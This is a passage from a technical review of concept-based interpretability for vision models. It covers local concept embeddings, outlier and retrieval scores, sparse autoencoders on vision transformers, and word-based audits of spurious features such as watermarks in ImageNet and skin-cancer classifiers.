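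Another measure, overlap, shows which concepts a network mixes up. The overlap of concept i with concept j is the share of i's vectors that lie closer to some vector of j than to any other vector of i. If 30 of 100 truck vectors are closer to a car vector than to any other truck vector, the overlap of "truck" with "car" is 0.30. Overlap with "car" was highest for "truck", followed by "bus". Mikriukov and colleagues point out that this is partly because cars were the most frequent concept after people. With more car vectors, one is more likely to lie close to a given truck vector.

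They also computed a separation score, which is higher when a concept lies further from the others. Trucks scored at most 0.12 in any network and cars at most 0.14, while zebras scored between 0.36 and 0.78. Cats and dogs were close together in all six networks. Other pairs were close only in some, and not always because they look alike. Boats and elephants were poorly separated in three networks, which the researchers attribute to the water in both kinds of picture. Capybaras scored between 0.35 and 0.74, so a concept can be well separated even if the network was not trained on it. They still ended up among the animals, sometimes mixed with bears, which are mostly brown in COCO.

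For a visual overview, the researchers compress the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then fit a mixture of up to 40 Gaussians, as PCX does with relevance vectors, and choose the number with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra Gaussians. Many concepts needed several Gaussians, and those of different concepts often overlapped. The plots are easier to read than a tree with thousands of leaves, but Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the compression distorts information, and they had rejected it for this reason in the first version. An auditor should therefore confirm any pattern in the full vectors. The tree avoids the distortion, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of vectors, and 3,212 vectors form 5.2 million pairs.

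### Retrieving a concept together with its context

For retrieval, Mikriukov and colleagues rank the vectors by their Euclidean distance from the query's vector. Because each vector separates an object from its background, the results tend to match the query in both object and background. A query image of a cat beside a monitor returned cats near monitors and laptops, and one of a person with a surfboard returned surfing and other water scenes. An image of a capybara with a person behind it returned more capybaras with people. In the three-channel example, a second cat beside a monitor would also get the weights (1, −1, 0), so its distance from the first would be 0, while the cat on the lawn is 1.4 away.

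The researchers took the baseball query that returned skiing as a hint of missing training data, but the match could also arise because the vector describes the background only as far as needed to exclude it from the mask. If the channels that separate a player from a baseball field also separate a skier from a slope, the two vectors will be similar, even if the layer otherwise represents grass and snow quite differently. An auditor could check this by comparing the activations of the two backgrounds directly.

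The same limitation applies to the watermarked horses. The fit may give negative weights to channels that respond to lettering, to keep the watermark out of the horse mask, and the vectors for marked horses could then end up close together. But a small mark covers few positions, so it has little effect on the loss. Even a clear cluster would not show that lettering raises the score for "horse". Fitting vectors to the watermark itself would show more clearly how the network represents it, but someone would first have to notice the watermark and draw masks for it.

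To measure retrieval, Mikriukov and colleagues used each of the 3,212 COCO vectors as a query and counted a result as relevant if it had the same label. The table gives mAP@k for the first 5 and the first 40 results in three layers of each network. The researchers did not test a middle layer of SWIN.

| Network | Middle layer, @5 | @40 | Deep layer, @5 | @40 | Last layer, @5 | @40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
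| YOLOv5 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| EfficientNet | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| DETR | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| ViT | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| SWIN | – | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of network. The four classifiers scored highest in the last layer, and the two detectors in the deep one. In DETR, the score dropped from 0.73 in the second transformer block to 0.39 in the sixth. Mikriukov and colleagues think the later blocks specialise in particular detections, while earlier ones do most of the general encoding. They note that DETR's developers had found little benefit from adding more than two or three blocks. They suggest that a retrieval test could identify such layers without retraining the network, but regard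 this as only a first indication.

A layer whose vectors outline objects accurately can still be poor for retrieval, so an auditor who chose a layer by the accuracy of its masks could choose badly. MobileNetV3's last layer had the most accurate masks of any network's last layer, with an overlap of 0.67, but its retrieval was among the worst. SWIN's last layer was much better at retrieval, with an mAP@5 of 0.70, although its overlap was only 0.55.

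Purity and mAP@k can also give different results, because purity depends on large clusters and mAP@5 only on the nearest few vectors. DETR's deep layer had the highest mAP@5 but a purity of just 0.48. This would happen if a concept formed many small, tight groups scattered among those of other concepts. A single query would then retrieve well within its own group but miss most of the concept, so starting from several different pictures would be sensible.

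Mikriukov and colleagues report that more than 20% of the nearest neighbours had a different label from the query. The share is presumably much larger for MobileNetV3, whose mAP@5 was never above 0.40. Not all of these neighbours are failures. If an image of a cat on a sofa returns a dog on a similar sofa, mAP@k counts an error, but the ranking may have correctly matched the context. The same happens when two annotators gave the same vehicle different labels. A low mAP@k can thus mean that the network confuses concepts, that it represents context strongly, or that the labels are inconsistent, and someone has to look at the images to tell which.

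The number of pictures per concept also affects the scores. In DETR's deep layer, mAP@5 was 0.92 for people, 0.71 for animals and 0.68 for vehicles. But people account for 500 of the 3,212 vectors, so a random result would be a person 16% of the time. The average animal concept has 109 vectors, so a random result would match it only 3% of the time.

Retrieval was easier in the first version, which used six concepts that are easy to tell apart: cars, motorcycles, aeroplanes, cats, horses and elephants. In YOLOv5, the researchers predicted the concept of a new mask from its five nearest neighbours, with an F1 score of 0.86. Using the nearest cluster average instead raised the score to 0.89. Joining the vectors from three layers into one raised the two scores slightly, to 0.87 and 0.91.

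### Flagging pictures by their total distance

The outlier score is the total distance from a picture's vector v to those of all other pictures with the same concept:

S(v) = Σ ‖v − v′‖

For example, suppose four pictures have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, 8). The first is at distances of 1, 1 and 10 from the others, which sum to a score of 12. The second and third score 11.8 and 11.6. The last is at distances of 10, 9.4 and 9.2, and its score of 28.7 is clearly the highest.

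As in the earlier example with watermarked horses, the smaller of two clusters gets the higher scores. Suppose nine vectors lie at 0 on a line and three at 10. Each of the three scores 9 × 10 = 90, against 30 for each of the nine, even though the three are identical and may show a normal sub-concept, such as distant cars. If a picture unlike any of the others is added with its vector at 4, it scores 9 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 54 and each of the three rises to 96, so the only isolated picture ranks below three whose vectors are identical.

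The reason is easiest to see with squared distances. For n vectors with the average μ,

Σ ‖v − v′‖² = n‖v − μ‖² + a constant

so ranking pictures by this sum is the same as ranking them by their distance from the average. Plain distances give a similar though not identical ranking. Mikriukov and colleagues fit one vector per picture because a single point describes a concept poorly, but their outlier score essentially goes back to measuring the distance from a single centre.

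An alternative outlier score is the distance to the nearest neighbour. In the example, it is 0 for all twelve grouped vectors and 4 for the isolated one, which now ranks first. However, two copies of the same faulty picture would both score 0, so neither would stand out. Using the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour solves this, but the choice of k then determines how large a group must be to count as normal. With k = 2, the group of three still scores 0. With k = 3, the third-nearest neighbour of each member is the isolated vector, at a distance of 6, so all three again rank above the isolated picture, which scores 4.

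Scoring pictures by density gives a similar result to using the nearest neighbour. If the two groups are modelled as Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the log-likelihood is only 1.1 lower at 10 than at 0, but 8 lower at 4. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest this kind of score as future work. They also suggest flagging pictures that belong to a Gaussian with a small weight. That would flag the group of three and probably miss the picture at 4, which would count as part of the large group.

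The best score depends on the fault. A minority of pictures that share a shortcut, such as a watermark, can form a compact group. Total distance may flag these pictures, but nearest-neighbour distance would miss them because they are close to each other. A picture with a one-off broken mask is more likely to be isolated. An auditor can look for both faults by inspecting a few pictures from each small cluster, then ranking all pictures by distance to their nearest neighbour.

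In the first version, Mikriukov and colleagues drew 50 random samples of pictures, clustered each sample, and marked the clusters that were too small or too mixed. They called a picture "hard" if it landed in a marked cluster in more than half of the samples that included it. Most of the pictures that were hard for both YOLOv5 and SSD showed small or partly hidden objects. Two networks can agree on such pictures because the objects are difficult to see, so agreement alone isn't evidence of a fault in either network.

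In the later version, the researchers inspected the ten pictures with the largest total distances for each of several concepts. Besides the broken masks and close-ups of single parts already mentioned, they found blurred or distorted pictures of cats and pictures with complex or unusual surroundings, such as a capybara's head among other animals.

A broken mask is a fault in the auditor's data and may be unrelated to the network. Masks made for the audit may not be part of the training data, and a classifier trained on image labels never uses masks.

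Unusual surroundings can make a picture an outlier because the background affects the vector. Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for cat faces. A cat with activations (4, 2) on a plain sofa can get a positive weight for fur. If a dog with activations (4, 0) lies next to it, any positive weight for fur would put the dog in the mask too. The weights (−1, 3) exclude the dog, giving the cat a score of 2 and the dog a score of −4. This vector is far from those of other cats, although the cat is ordinary. Such pictures may still be difficult for the network, but the outlier score doesn't distinguish unusual objects from unusual surroundings.

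Mikriukov and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a variant that would separate the effect of the object from that of its background. The auditor would paste the same object onto many random backgrounds and fit one vector to all the resulting images. A cat that remained an outlier would then have to be unusual itself. The variant would lose the context that makes retrieval useful, so an auditor might want both kinds of vector.

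These examples are the only evidence for the outlier score. Mikriukov and colleagues don't report what share of the flagged images had a real problem, or what share of randomly chosen images would. They also didn't check whether images with large total distances produce more wrong predictions, although COCO's labels make the two detectors' mistakes easy to count.

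## 2024 to 2026: finding concepts in vision transformers

An auditor can fit local concept embeddings in most vision transformers, but has to choose a concept and outline it in every image. Clustering and matrix factorisation require neither step, but researchers developed them mainly for convolutional networks, which differ from transformers in ways that matter for finding concepts.

Attention mixes information from all the patches, so a patch token in the lower left may respond to something in the upper right. Some transformers also have a summary token for the whole image, and their prediction may depend on this token alone. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) left out the last layer's patch tokens because only that layer's summary token had affected the training of their four models.

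Transformer activations can also be negative, which rules out ordinary non-negative factorisation, because adding non-negative amounts of vectors without negative entries can't produce a negative number. Semi-non-negative factorisation allows negative entries in the concept vectors and keeps only the amounts non-negative. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried it with 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, a transformer trained on pictures without labels or captions. The factorisation accounted for 67% of the variation in the activations, while a sparse autoencoder of the same size accounted for 90%.

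### How a sparse autoencoder describes an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It trains on small batches, so it can handle big collections such as the roughly 250 million patch tokens from ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures, at 196 per picture. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has channels, because networks may use overlapping directions to represent more concepts than they have channels.

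In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, applied to transformers, the encoder computes one amount per entry from the activation x:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b terms are learned constants. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the amounts:

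x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, that is, a concept vector. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the amounts, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has two channels, the dictionary has four entries, and all the constants are zero. The activation is (5, −4).

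| Entry | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder output | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mane | (1, 0) | (1, 0.75) | 2 | 2 |
| Lettering | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1.25) | 5 | 5 |
| Grass | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −5 | 0 |
| Water | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −4 | 0 |

The decoder gives 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (5, −4), so the error is zero. The encoder needs its own weights because the two directions are not perpendicular. Taking the dot product of the activation with each direction would give 5 for "mane" and 6.2 for "lettering" instead of the correct 2 and 5.

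With more directions than channels, many descriptions fit an activation equally well. Amounts of 0, 10, 1 and 4 also rebuild (5, −4) exactly, but they add up to 15 instead of 7, so the first description has the smaller L1 penalty. The penalty also makes training push the amounts below their true values. For example, the activation (3, −4) is exactly 5 units of "lettering", but with λ = 2, an amount of 5 gives a loss of 10, while an amount of 4 gives a loss of 9 (an error of 1 plus a penalty of 8).

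A top-k autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest amounts. With k = 2, the example is unchanged. With k = 1, only "lettering" remains, so the result is (3, −4), with an error of 4.

### Ranking pictures and locating the concept

As with factorisation, the auditor retrieves pictures for an entry by sorting them by the entry's amount. An autoencoder that reads summary tokens gives one amount per picture, which makes sorting simple but doesn't show where the concept is. An autoencoder that reads patch tokens gives one amount per patch. The auditor can rank patches or shade them to outline the concept, but has to combine their amounts to rank whole pictures.

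*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) counts the patches whose amount exceeds a small threshold, which favours concepts that fill the picture. Suppose a watermark covers 4 of 196 patches with an amount of 8 each, while in another picture the same entry has an amount of 0.5 on 30 patches of wire fence. Counting patches ranks the fence first, but averaging the amount over all patches ranks the watermark first (0.16 against 0.08). For small marks, ranking by the amount on the strongest patch is probably safest.

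Lim and colleagues trained their autoencoder on both the summary token and the patch tokens. It has 49,152 entries and takes its input from the eleventh of twelve layers in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They average the loss over all tokens, so the summary token contributes only 1/197 of it, and the dictionary will mostly reflect the patches. A dictionary trained on patches alone could miss some concepts altogether. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found that some concepts in DINOv2 occur only in certain tokens, such as the extra "register" tokens, and capture properties of the whole scene, including lighting and motion blur.

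Even when the patches where a feature is most active form a clear outline, they may not show what caused the activation, because attention moves information between patches. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace a feature's activation back to the input patches that produced it, much as relevance propagation does for a class score. In CLIP, these patches often differed from the ones where the feature was most active. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also required eyes and a nose, so they describe it as a "roaring face". Inserting the traced patches into images restored or suppressed features more effectively than inserting the most active ones.

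Lim and colleagues also use class labels to sort through the thousands of entries. For each entry, p_c is class c's share of the total amount, and the label entropy is

entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is 0 if an entry responds to only one class and 0.69 if it responds equally to two. Entries with low entropy tended to represent a particular class, while those with high entropy could represent a shared style. The researchers could not interpret many of the rarely active entries with high entropy. One entry responded to the printed word "milk", so a dictionary can contain concepts for lettering and might help find watermarks. But a watermark found only in horse images would have the same low entropy as a concept for horses.

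### How much the entries improve on single channels

People find a set of pictures easier to name if it shows one thing. Pach and colleagues (2025) measure this in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* with a "monosemanticity score" for each entry or channel. The score is the average cosine similarity between the DINOv2 representations of two pictures, taken over all pairs. Each pair is weighted by the product of the entry's or channel's values for the two pictures, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. It would give a score of about 0.0001 to an entry that responds fully to 10 identical pictures out of 1,000 and not at all to the rest. The reported scores reach 1.00, so they must come from a proper weighted average.

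The autoencoders were trained on the summary tokens of a large CLIP model, using ImageNet. The best original channel scored 0.01 in every layer tested. In dictionaries with no more entries than the layer has channels, the best entry scored 0.57 to 0.73 for a top-k autoencoder and 0.82 to 0.86 for a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, which organises its dictionary in nested groups. With 64 times as many entries, both reached 1.00. These are only the best scores, but about 90% of the entries in the smallest Matryoshka dictionary also scored higher than the original channels.

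The rescaling exaggerates the gap. A value of 0 becomes a weight of 0.5 for a channel that ranges from −4 to 4, but a weight of 0 for an SAE entry that ranges from 0 to 4. If 1% of pictures have a value of 4 and nearly all others have 0, pairs within that 1% make up about 0.04% of the channel's total weight and all of the entry's. The channel's score is then close to the average similarity of random pictures, whatever its top pictures show.

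In a user study with 1,000 questions, people saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the more focused set. The majority choice agreed with the score 79% of the time, from 56% when the two scores were nearly equal to 94% when they were very different. This supports using the score to rank entries. Since no original CLIP channel scored above 0.01, the score is of little use for comparing those channels with one another.

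The autoencoder also captures less of the variation in the activations when its entries are purer. It accounted for 31% of the variation with one active entry per picture, 67% with 20, and 75% with 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise, which leaves out a third of the variation. A rare watermark could be in that third, so not finding an entry for it is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

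### Changing an entry to see what it does

To test whether an entry affects the prediction, Stevens and colleagues change its amount and run the rest of the model on the altered activation. In the example above, setting "lettering" to 0 changes (5, −4) to (2, 0). Real autoencoders don't rebuild activations exactly, so the researchers first record the reconstruction error, x − x̂, and add it back after the change. Otherwise, the error could also change the prediction.

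When the researchers reduced a "blue feathers" entry for a picture of a blue jay, a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" entry in every patch of a beach picture. The model then relabelled the sand as earth or water, while the other regions stayed largely unchanged. Both results are what we would expect if the labels are right. However, the researchers found these entries by exploring interactively and give no success rate, so it is unclear how often a plausible entry would fail the test.

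Lim and colleagues ran a larger test on CLIP's ImageNet classification. Replacing the activations with ones rebuilt from the dictionary reduced accuracy from 68.3% to 64.8%, and removing all dictionary entries reduced it to 0.1%. Removing the entries most often active for each class reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of random entries. These results show that the dictionary contains information the classifier needs, but not that any one entry has the meaning a person gives it.

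Lim and colleagues' study of adaptation shows why a concept's presence and its effect on classification need separate tests. They compared CLIP with a version adapted by MaPLe, a method that adds trainable tokens and leaves the original weights unchanged. On the flower classes used for training, accuracy rose from 56% to 88%, but the most active dictionary entries hardly changed. An average of 10.8 entries per class were highly active in both versions, and only 0.01 were new after adaptation. They conclude that adaptation mostly connected existing concepts to the right classes. Satellite pictures were an exception, with 4.1 new entries per class. The dictionary used for both versions was trained on the original CLIP, so it could have missed a concept that only the adapted version has. Still, two models can share nearly all their active concepts and classify very differently, which an auditor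 who looked only at the concepts would miss.

Pach and colleagues changed entries in the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They gave it a white picture, set one entry at a time to 100, and asked for a one-word description. The similarity between the word and the entry's top pictures rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random class names scored 0.185 and correct ones 0.283, so the increase was about half the difference between those two scores. The word can also serve as a rough label for the entry, although CLIP itself supplied the similarity measure.

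### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Training starts from random weights, and a second run on the same data may give a different dictionary. To measure this, Fel and colleagues pair each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, choosing the pairs that maximise the average cosine similarity. This average is the stability. For DINOv2 they report:

| Method | Stability | Variation accounted for |
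|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with L1 penalty | 0.71 | 84% |
| Top-k autoencoder | 0.54 | 90% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.93 | 67% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89% |

They interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts survived and the other half are new. The same average could also arise if every entry had shifted. In the first case, an auditor could run the training twice and keep the concepts that recur, but in the second there would be no exact matches.

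The archetypal autoencoder, their remedy, requires each entry to be a weighted average of real activations. Using all the activations would be too expensive, so they first reduce them to 32,000 k-means centres, the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to 1. With centres at (4, 0) and (0, 2), for example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the entry (3, 0.5). The relaxed version allows a small correction Λ, which improves the reconstruction. Entries therefore stay close to the data, whereas an ordinary autoencoder can learn directions where there are no images.

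Stability improves greatly with almost no loss in reconstruction quality, but some of the gain may have other causes. The published pseudocode initializes every dictionary with the first centres on the list, so the four runs had the same starting point if they shared a list. The new dictionary's entries are also more alike, which makes them easier to match between runs. The highest similarity between two entries was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the top-k autoencoder. Neither explanation rules out a real improvement, and repeating the test with new centres for each run would help show how large it is.

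Stable entries could still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether the entries match known concepts. They made twelve sets of collages, each showing four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and trained dictionaries with one entry per object. They measured how accurately the best entry for each object indicated whether the object was present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder scored 94% and the top-k version 81%. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with a pool of 9 and 80% with a pool of 20, so 81% may be hardly better than guessing on the larger pools. In another test, the new entries were also closer to the weights classifiers use to compute class scores. For a transformer with the largest dictionary, the average best match rose from 0.29 to 0.50.

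Dictionaries learned separately for each model have no common list of entries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses one shared set of values for how strongly each entry is present in an image, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activations from those values. An auditor can then look up the same entry in several models.

### Entries that split or merge concepts

A dictionary may contain several entries for what a person sees as one concept. Stevens and colleagues found a single CLIP entry for accidents, which responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2 they found only entries for particular visual aspects, such as crumpled metal. They suggest that CLIP learned to group these pictures from captions. The split may reflect a real difference between the models, but a larger dictionary can also split a concept just because it has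 more entries. An auditor who ranks pictures by one of these entries will miss the pictures that fall under the others.

Merging is more dangerous in an audit, and the sparsity rule encourages it. Suppose "horse" and "watermark" are perpendicular directions, and a marked horse contains one unit of each. Two separate entries would each need an amount of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single "marked horse" entry, halfway between them, rebuilds the same activation with an amount of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. In a top-k autoencoder, the merged entry uses one of the k places instead of two. The dictionary may then contain "horse" for unmarked pictures and "marked horse" for the others. Sorting by "horse" would put the marked horses last, and an auditor might mistake "marked horse" for a second, harmless horse concept.

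The Matryoshka autoencoder partly solves this problem. Its loss adds up several reconstruction errors, one for each nested group of entries. In Pach and colleagues' version, the smallest group contains the first 6.25% of the dictionary, and the next groups extend to 18.75%, 43.75% and 100%. The first group must be enough to reconstruct every picture without the later entries, so it should contain general concepts such as "horse", leaving the details to later entries. For a given dictionary size, this version accounted for 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variation. Training still favours merging two concepts that nearly always occur together, because describing them as one takes fewer entries at every level.

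### Concepts as curved surfaces

SAEs rely on the assumption that a concept is a direction and that a larger value along it means more of the concept. Suppose instead that the representation of a car moves along a quarter circle as the viewpoint changes, from (1, 0) for the front to (0, 1) for the side. The best single direction is (0.71, 0.71), which gives a score of 1 for the middle of the arc and 0.71 for either end, so a front view would look like a weak example of a car. An unusual picture at (0.5, 0.5) would also score 0.71 although it lies off the arc, so the score can't distinguish it from an ordinary front view. An SAE could place several entries along the arc, but they would look like separate concepts.

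Vielhaben and colleagues therefore define a concept as a surface of any shape. They compress the representations with UMAP, as Mikriukov and colleagues did for their plots, and apply HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and marks isolated points as noise. They then score each token by how close it is to each region. A region can follow a curve, so front and side views of an object may fall in the same one if there are enough pictures of the angles in between.

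To test this definition, they compared the layers of four transformers by their concepts, assuming that each layer should most resemble a neighbouring one. The table gives the share of layers for which this held. The models are, in order, one trained on labels, CLIP, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

| Concepts | Patch tokens | Summary token |
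|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.45, 0.90, 1.00, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.72, 0.50, 0.33 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.81, 0.90, 0.81, 0.70 | 0.33, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 |
| K-means | 0.90, 0.90, 0.81, 1.00 | 0.83, 0.91, 0.50, 0.66 |
| Curved surfaces | 0.90, 1.00, 0.90, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.83, 0.75 |

Curved surfaces did best for the summary token. For patch tokens, their lead over k-means was at most about one layer per model, and principal components did better in DINO. The test supports using curved surfaces to compare layers, but a method could pass it without finding concepts that people recognise. The test also did not include sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether an auditor should replace them with curved surfaces.

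HDBSCAN classified many tokens as noise. Vielhaben and colleagues think this may be because they could sample only a quarter of ImageNet's training images. A noise point may therefore belong to a concept with too few sampled examples, so an auditor can't assume it is an outlier.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes instead that concepts are convex regions, which contain every point between any two of their points. An attention head outputs weighted averages of vectors, and the model adds the outputs of several heads together. A token could therefore be a mixture of typical cases, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. The quarter circle in the car example is not convex, so the two proposals would differ on whether the picture at (0.5, 0.5) belongs to the concept.

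### Testing a label against held-out and edited pictures

In most of these studies, people name an entry by looking at its top pictures. But those pictures may have other things in common, and they depend on the collection. When Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2 for a "Brazil" concept, they found an entry that responded to their pictures of Brazil. They rejected the label because the entry's top pictures in ImageNet were of lamps. The label would have seemed convincing from the Brazil pictures alone. Vielhaben and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which an entry for a colour looks like a dog concept because only dogs have that colour in the collection.

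The pictures in which an entry is most active can also be untypical. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, give the example of an entry for pale staining in tissue samples, which may respond most strongly to empty slides. They gave example pictures to a language model that can read images, had it write a label, and then had it pick the held-out pictures that fit the label. If the label is right, these should be the pictures in which the entry is active. For tissue and satellite pictures, labels written from the most extreme examples had F1 scores of 64% and 65%, while labels written from a wider range of examples had scores of 70% and 71%. Random answers would score 50%.

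Contrasting examples can help to separate the concept from whatever accompanies it. Meissen and colleagues compared several sources for the pictures without the concept:

| Pictures without the concept | Synthetic faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Most similar real pictures | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Generated pairs | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

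To generate a pair, the researchers move a picture's representation up and down along the concept vector and turn both results back into pictures. These pairs helped with faces, where glasses or a hat can disappear while the rest stays the same. With a second language model, however, random pictures did better even for faces. The generated pairs made results worse elsewhere, and the researchers point out that nobody knows what a picture of open water should look like with the water removed.

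The labels for SAE entries scored only 60% to 70%, which means that many labels fit loosely or that many entries have no simple meaning. Good labels can score higher on this test. When the researchers used concept vectors trained on known facial attributes, the true labels scored 88% and the generated ones 85% to 88%. The balanced test sets also make the labels look more precise than they would be if active pictures were rare. If a label catches 70% of the active pictures and wrongly includes 30% of the others, its precision is 70% when half of the pictures are active, but about 2% when only one in a hundred is.

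An auditor can test a label more directly with edited pairs, changing only the supposed concept in a picture and measuring the entry's amount before and after. If erasing the watermark from a horse picture lowers the amount from 5 to 0, the label "watermark" is plausible. If the amount falls only to 4.8, the entry mostly represents something else in the picture. This test complements the experiments in which Stevens and colleagues changed the entry and observed the answer, because those experiments test what an entry does rather than what activates it.

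Pairs that differ in only one respect are hard to obtain. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. It approximates the pairs by matching pictures from the two groups to minimize the total distance between their representations. This assumes that the distance reflects everything except the digit. If the model barely represents stroke width, the matched pictures may differ in it, but this should also have little effect on the entry.

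Automatic editing can change the wrong part of an image. Delzer and Bender describe methods that look for a small, meaningful change that alters a classifier's output. In their example, the classifier was supposed to recognise smiles. A correct edit changed the mouth, while a false one left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque. Pairing the original image with the false edit would be useless for testing a "smile" label, but the edit suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark. An auditor should therefore compare the original and edited images pixel by pixel before drawing conclusions from the change in the entry.

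## 2025 to 2026: searching and checking large models and image collections by concept

Inspecting dictionary entries one by one takes too long for a large model. The autoencoder that Lim and colleagues trained has 49,152 entries, and even a ResNet50 has 2,048 channels in its last hidden layer. Several recent methods therefore use a second model for part of the inspection, usually CLIP or a related model. These models turn both pictures and texts into vectors, called embeddings, and place a picture close to texts that describe it, so an auditor can search with words.

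### Searching a classifier with words

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, make the channels of a classifier searchable. Their method has four steps:

1. For each channel, collect the images that activate it most (30 were enough on ImageNet). Crop each image to the part that matters to the channel, using the relevance scores of Achtibat and colleagues.
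2. Embed the crops with a CLIP-type model and average the results, which gives one vector per channel.
3. Embed a search text and rank the channels by how well they match it.
4. Compute how relevant the matching channels are to the classifier's predictions, to see which classes use them.

With s for cosine similarity, the score in the third step is

score = s(text, channel) − s(empty text, channel)

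Suppose one channel has a similarity of 0.27 to "watermark" and 0.15 to an empty text, while another has similarities of 0.26 and 0.22. Subtracting the second number from the first gives scores of 0.12 and 0.04, so the second channel, which resembles almost any text, scores much lower.

Dreyer and colleagues searched the channels of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The query "watermark" returned channels for watermarks and other text overlaid on pictures, which earlier studies had found mostly by chance. The query "person" returned one channel for hijabs and one for dark skin. The dark skin channel was relevant to the class "steel drum", which may point to a fairness problem. No channel matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, so the classifier might benefit from more pictures of them.

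A word search finds only the concepts someone thinks to search for. To find others, the researchers compared the channels with a list of expected words and inspected each channel that matched no word on the list better than it matched the empty text. For the class "ox", they found channels for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which appear with oxen in the dataset.

The same vectors can reveal differences between two models. A ResNet50 with less training used one mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the better-trained version had a separate concept for the dog.

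Averaging the crops can hide a channel that responds to several things, like the one Achtibat and colleagues found for watermarks, whiskers and spider's webs. If half of a channel's crops show watermarks and half show whiskers, and CLIP represents the two as perpendicular vectors of equal length, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to each. The channel may then rank below others that matter less. To flag such channels, Dreyer and colleagues split the crops into two clusters and compute 1 minus the cosine similarity between the cluster averages, which is 1 in this example. Vision transformers scored worse than ResNets on such measures, so with a transformer it may be better to search the entries of a sparse autoencoder, which the method also allows.

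### Comparing the channels with what a class should need

To audit one class, the auditor writes two lists of texts. For "ox", the valid list includes curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body, and the spurious list includes palm trees and carts. Each channel gets two scores, one for its best match on each list. A channel is suspicious if it matches the spurious list and is relevant to predictions of "ox".

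Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 more ImageNet classes and found relevant spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This doesn't show that the features cause mistakes. For "ox", the researchers also generated pictures with spurious features but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox pictures. A single feature (an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart) had little effect, and the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.98. Combining all three can mislead the network, as the AUROC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the generated pictures. The researchers didn't test whether the network fails to recognize an ox in unusual surroundings.

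The most detailed audit concerns skin cancer. The researchers trained a VGG-16 on a public set of skin photographs to tell melanoma from other lesions, then searched the model using a CLIP model trained on skin photographs. Their list of valid concepts, which included "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", followed the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to remember the signs of melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Their list of spurious concepts contained hairs, plasters, red skin, rulers, skin markings and dark picture corners.

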